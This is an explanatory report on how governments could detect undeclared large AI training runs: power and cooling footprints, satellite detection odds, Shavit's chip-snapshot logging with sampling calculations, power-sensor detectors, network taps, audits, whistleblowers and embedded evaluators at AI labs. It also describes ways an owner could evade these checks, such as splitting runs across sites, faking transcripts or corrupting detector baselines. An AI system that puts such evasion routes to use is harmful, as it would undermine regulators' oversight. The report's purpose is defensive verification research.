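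### What 45 megawatts looks like

Consider the cluster of 32,000 H100s that could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If each chip accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling:

32,000 × 1.4 kilowatts = 44,800 kilowatts ≈ 45 megawatts

Other sources give roughly similar figures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts, which scales to 42 megawatts for this cluster. Starting from 1.25 kilowatts per chip for the servers, Epoch AI's allowances for networking and peak cooling would bring the total to between 55 and 64 megawatts. That range is closer to the power the site would be built to supply on a hot day, and so to the capacity of the equipment visible from above.

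A gigawatt can serve around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so this cluster would use as much electricity as about 45,000 homes. The local power company would almost certainly notice such a large customer. Most data centres are far smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 sites are above 0.1 megawatts, of which 335 to 1,325 are above 10 megawatts.

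A capacity of 45 megawatts is modest for an AI site, though. It is about 4% of the capacity of Amazon's New Carlisle site and 7% of the 691 megawatts that TechSpot gives for Meta's Prometheus. Although the cluster would be noticeable among the surrounding buildings, it would not stand out from the hundreds of other large data centres. It could also be missing from Epoch AI's list because of its size.

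Newer chips make such a site even less distinctive, since Rubin chips could complete the same run on about 20 megawatts, or about 4.5 megawatts in 8-bit formats. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, in a little over three years a 10-megawatt cluster could do the work of one that needs 45 megawatts today.

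### The chance that someone notices

Koopmanschap and Barten come closest to estimating how likely an undeclared site is to be found, although they don't give a probability. They consider how well each method works for sites of four sizes. The table adds the power that Rubin chips would need for the same peak 8-bit speed, based on the chip's figures given earlier.

| Size (H100 equivalents) | Power with H100s | Power with Rubin chips | Prospects if the owner hides nothing |
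|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 28 MW | Detectable |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2.8 MW | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 0.3 MW | Much harder, since many buildings have similar cooling |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 0.03 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container with no noticeable outside cooling |

The sharp change below 10 megawatts comes from the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space but usually has cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building is unusual. Below 5 to 10 megawatts, this equipment is no longer economical, so owners use more common types.

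Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis of public data. The figure also assumes H100s. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s would draw only 2.8 megawatts if it used Rubin chips, which is in the range where detection is already difficult. An authority should therefore measure detectability in megawatts and revise its estimate with each generation of chips.

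Confidence in finding hardware is even lower if its owner actively hides it. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, although they consider the largest difficult to conceal. A developer could also spread a training run over several smaller sites, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists as an obstacle to finding undeclared clusters. That would involve more buildings, suppliers and staff, so more people might reveal the project.

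The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated a slightly different quantity, the amount of computing power China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* gives a range of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's total, with 80% confidence. The estimate assumes that China begins a year before an international agreement and that both governments carry out their plans competently. At the end of 2025, that share of the world's total would have been roughly 20,000 to 280,000 H100 equivalents. Most of that range is enough for the 32,000-chip example, even with much better enforcement than exists now.

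As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its list of sites covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. That is impressive for a group without legal powers, but it doesn't settle whether owners who hide their sites could be found. Most of the owners on the list were not hiding, and many had announced their sites to investors or applied for tax relief.

### Capacity and use

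An official could use a buyer's name, an address and a power estimate to work out that a company probably has about 32,000 chips in a particular building. The official could not tell from this evidence whether the company had trained a model there, because the building needs about the same cooling whatever the chips compute.

The user of the chips can be uncertain even when the owner is known. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google as the owner but marks its entry for Google DeepMind as a user "speculative". Thermal satellite images can show whether a site is active by day and night, and the satellite company SatVu has used them to observe a cryptocurrency mine, according to DataCentreNews UK. But steady heat is not enough to identify a training cluster, because a mine that runs around the clock also gives off heat steadily.

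A power company's meter readings are somewhat more informative, because a large training run draws steadier power than serving users does. But the meter measures the whole site, so if a developer trains a model on half its chips and serves users with the rest, the readings show only the total. They also can't show whether the developer did one reportable training run or many small ones. To find that out, officials would need logs from the machines or access to the site.

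## Checking what an owner's chips were used for

An owner-operator holds all the records of what its chips did, and there are no compute provider's records to check them against. The software that schedules jobs on a cluster normally logs which job ran on which chips, but the owner controls that software and could delete a run from the log before an inspector arrived. Without a provider's records, officials would need records that the owner can't secretly alter, instruments that somebody else controls, or people inside the company who are willing to talk to them.

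### Records made by the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that the chips themselves keep the records. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) During training, a chip's memory always holds part of the model's current parameters, and a copy of them is evidence of what the chip was doing. The scheme would work like this:

1. Governments keep a directory of who owns each AI chip. The chips accept only approved firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware.
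2. At random moments, on average every ten days in Shavit's example, the firmware pauses the chip and copies the parameters in its memory to the owner's storage. It also computes a hash of this snapshot, a short code that practically no other data would produce, and saves the hash where the owner can't change it.
3. The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, with its settings, its training data in order, and copies of the whole model at regular intervals.
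4. An inspector picks chips at random from the directory, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes.
5. For each hash, the owner has to produce the transcript of the run that the snapshot came from. The inspector tests whether the transcript is genuine and then uses it to work out how large the run was.

The snapshots have to be taken at random times because an owner that knew when the next one was due could load a different model just before it. An owner that hid a training run would have hashes on its chips that it could not explain with an accurate transcript without admitting to the run.

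To test a transcript, the inspector chooses a few pairs of neighbouring copies of the model, repeats the training between them, and checks that the result is close to the later copy. It won't match exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences. Repeating 1% of a 10^26 FLOP run takes 10^24 FLOP, or about a month on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation.

This test is the least certain part of the scheme. Researchers have fooled earlier versions of it with fake transcripts, and Shavit leaves a provably secure version to future work. Some tricks are simple to counter. To stop an owner from presenting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended, the rules could require every run to start from random numbers that the inspector can reproduce. They could also require the owner to log a hash of its settings and training data before the run begins, which would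 make it much harder to invent a transcript afterwards. But logging the data in advance doesn't easily extend to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data during the run. Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning, so this gap matters more than it did in 2023.

### How many chips to inspect

An inspector doesn't need to check every chip. If a fraction p of the owner's chips took part in an undeclared run, a randomly chosen chip has a probability of 1 − p of having had nothing to do with it. The chance that a sample of n chips includes at least one that took part is therefore:

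1 − (1 − p)^n

Take an owner with 100,000 H100s that secretly used 32,000 of them for 90 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Here p is 0.32, and for an inspector who samples ten chips:

1 − 0.68^10 ≈ 0.98

The owner could instead use 8,000 chips for a year, which lowers p to 0.08. Inspecting ten chips would then reveal the run only 57% of the time, so the inspector would need a larger sample.

| Undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP | Chips owned | Share used | Sample for 90% detection | Sample for 99% detection |
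|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 H100s for 90 days | 100,000 | 32% | 6 | 12 |
| 8,000 H100s for a year | 100,000 | 8% | 28 | 56 |
| 32,000 H100s for 90 days | 1 million | 3.2% | 71 | 142 |
| 8,000 H100s for a year | 1 million | 0.8% | 287 | 574 |

Shavit also accounts for chips that took part but logged no useful snapshot. At one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip has a 95% chance of logging at least one in 30 days. Snapshots from before the run crossed the legal threshold don't prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped there, so Shavit promises reliable detection only for runs of twice the threshold. To catch runs of 10^26 FLOP, a government would set the threshold at 5 × 10^25. In the 90-day example, this leaves 45 days of incriminating snapshots, and ten chips still give a 98% chance of detection.

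Shavit's own figures are more cautious because they assume that chips run at full speed, which lets an owner hide a run on fewer of them. To have a 90% chance of detecting a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP by an owner with 100,000 H100s, the inspector would have to check 60 chips a year, which is still only 0.06% of the owner's chips.

The calculation assumes that every chip is in the directory and keeps a log. No number of inspections would find a run on chips that the directory omits. Shavit would also let owners exempt some chips, because AI chips do other scientific work and the firmware can't reliably distinguish that work from training. An owner with 100,000 H100s that exempted a third of them could complete the whole 90-day run on exempt chips. One remedy is to limit the networking between exempt chips, but inspectors would need a way to confirm that the limits were still in place.

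### Devices outside the chip

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, treats logging of this kind as one of six largely independent layers of checking. The working paper is about states that suspect each other of cheating, so it sets a high standard for security. A government checking a domestic company has an easier task because it can punish the company for refusing to cooperate.

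| Layer | What has to be installed | What it would show | Readiness | Trade secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Approved firmware and secret keys, built in at the factory | The code and data each chip ran | Features exist, but hackers can probably defeat them | Few if the features work; models and data if they fail |
| Network taps | Devices on the links between servers or chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared job | Needs development; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware | Data that passes between chips |
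| Power and other sensors | Sensors on chips or racks, plus a secure cluster for analysis | Whether declared jobs explain all the computing | Several technical problems unsolved | Whole transcripts, if the secure cluster leaks |
| Whistleblower programme | No equipment | What employees know | Ready | Limited to agreed subjects |
| Staff interviews | No equipment | Contradictions between accounts | Well-established method | Limited to agreed questions |
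| National intelligence | No equipment on site | What agencies can discover | Already in use | Outside the owner's control |

The chip's own security features would reveal the most about what it was used for, but Baker and colleagues doubt that today's versions could withstand a determined owner with physical access. They cite an Intel report that lists 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of these features. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that the gap between commercial security and what a treaty would need "remains substantial but is narrowing".

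Sensors avoid this problem because the inspector supplies them. The inspector would estimate how much computing the chips did from their power use, subtract the declared jobs and ask about the remainder. The estimate can't be exact. If it is off by 10% at a site with 100,000 H100s, the equivalent of 10,000 chips could be doing undeclared work, enough for 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year.

In a 2026 experiment on a single chip, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the chip's power cables instead of relying on its built-in sensors, because the owner controls the software that reads those sensors and could make it report false values. They point out that inspectors would need physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. The probe could also expose trade secrets, since other researchers have used signals of this kind to reconstruct a model's design and parameters.

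*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a November 2026 preprint by Tom Kimpson, tests a detector trained only on declared work. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use of a model, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But it depends on a recording of the declared work made on the owner's chips, and an owner who corrupts that recording can blind the detector without raising an alarm.

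The test used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, far fewer than the 405 billion in Meta's. If every chip in a cluster of 32,000 set off a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 87,000 a day. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but even a much lower rate would be a problem. Inspectors would have to monitor only a sample of chips, or respond only when many chips raised an alarm together, which seems reasonable because a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at once.

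Network taps are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The tap would make it harder to take a secretly trained model out of the building, but it would not directly prevent the training. Inspectors would need more taps on the network inside the cluster to observe the training itself.

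### Cost, secrecy and chips already sold

Shavit's scheme adds overhead by pausing chips, storing transcripts and repeating parts of runs. Shavit gives no total but expects developers to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than 20%. For a 90-day run that would cost $173 million at rental prices, these overheads are about $1.7 million and $35 million. Storage could be a particular burden, since one saved copy of a large model may take up terabytes. An inspector can't tell whether a single snapshot came from a large run, so the owner would also have to keep transcripts of its small runs, which don't concern regulators but would account for most of the records.

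Inspectors would be comparatively cheap. Shavit estimates that they would have to check 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, assuming 10 million chips that are each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Catching a run of 10^26 FLOP with the same probability would take about 23.

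Developers will object more strongly to handing over transcripts, which contain the model, its training data and the methods behind it. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster" that both sides have checked and that is disconnected from the outside world. The owner would first give the inspector only hashes of the transcript, and later load the transcript itself into the cluster. The inspector would learn only whether the transcript passed the tests. Baker and colleagues still list building such clusters among the open tasks, so this plan is not yet a working safeguard.

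Chips already in use are the hardest problem. In 2023 Shavit wrote that companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and expected these chips to matter less as newer ones became faster. Their share of the world's computing power will shrink, but 32,000 old H100s will still be able to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so owners could still use them to cross a fixed threshold. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Adding sensors to existing chips should be cheaper, although a precise check might need one for every chip, which would mean millions of sensors.

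### Inspectors, auditors and employees

Governments can already use some simpler methods. An inspector acting under the Defense Production Act, for example, could ask for a cluster's job logs and compare them with the electricity bill. A 90-day run on 32,000 H100s uses about 97 gigawatt-hours, so the bill would contradict logs that showed the chips idle during those months. This comparison wouldn't expose an owner that recorded a training run as serving customers, and an inspector can read only the logs the owner has kept. Requiring owners to keep logs for several years would help, at little cost and without new technology.

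Baker and colleagues regard financial audits as a supplement to stronger checks because a company can forge documents. Auditors could still notice implausible claims, such as an AI company's claim that it used $1 billion worth of computing for weather simulations.

Employees are harder to deceive. Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529 contributors, and a company hiding a training run of that size would need many employees to stay silent, though perhaps fewer as AI takes over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors. They would also let employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, so that staff could recognise false ones.

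### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside experts work inside their companies as "embedded evaluators". Anthropic says its evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding remain unsettled. Anthropic will pay its first evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, which is also its business partner.

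The most developed arrangement is with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

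METR may be able to see records of how Anthropic uses its chips, but press accounts of their agreement don't mention job logs or chip-hours. The list of what Anthropic withholds includes customer data, legally privileged information and details of its models' architecture, but not compute records. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company considers information about compute and training too commercially sensitive to publish, and gives evaluators deep access partly for that reason.

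The exclusions would make a check on compute harder but not impossible. METR could calculate the size of a run from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran, without knowing the model's architecture. It would have more trouble confirming that chips listed as serving customers were doing so, because the evidence might count as customer data.

A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* argues that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. That is a fair criticism of a general audit, but adding up chip-hours by project is a much smaller job, which one evaluator with access to the job logs could probably do. The evaluator would still depend on the company to keep honest logs.

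Embedded evaluators would add more at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which own most of their hardware, than at Anthropic and OpenAI, because compute providers already have independent records of how much capacity those two companies use.
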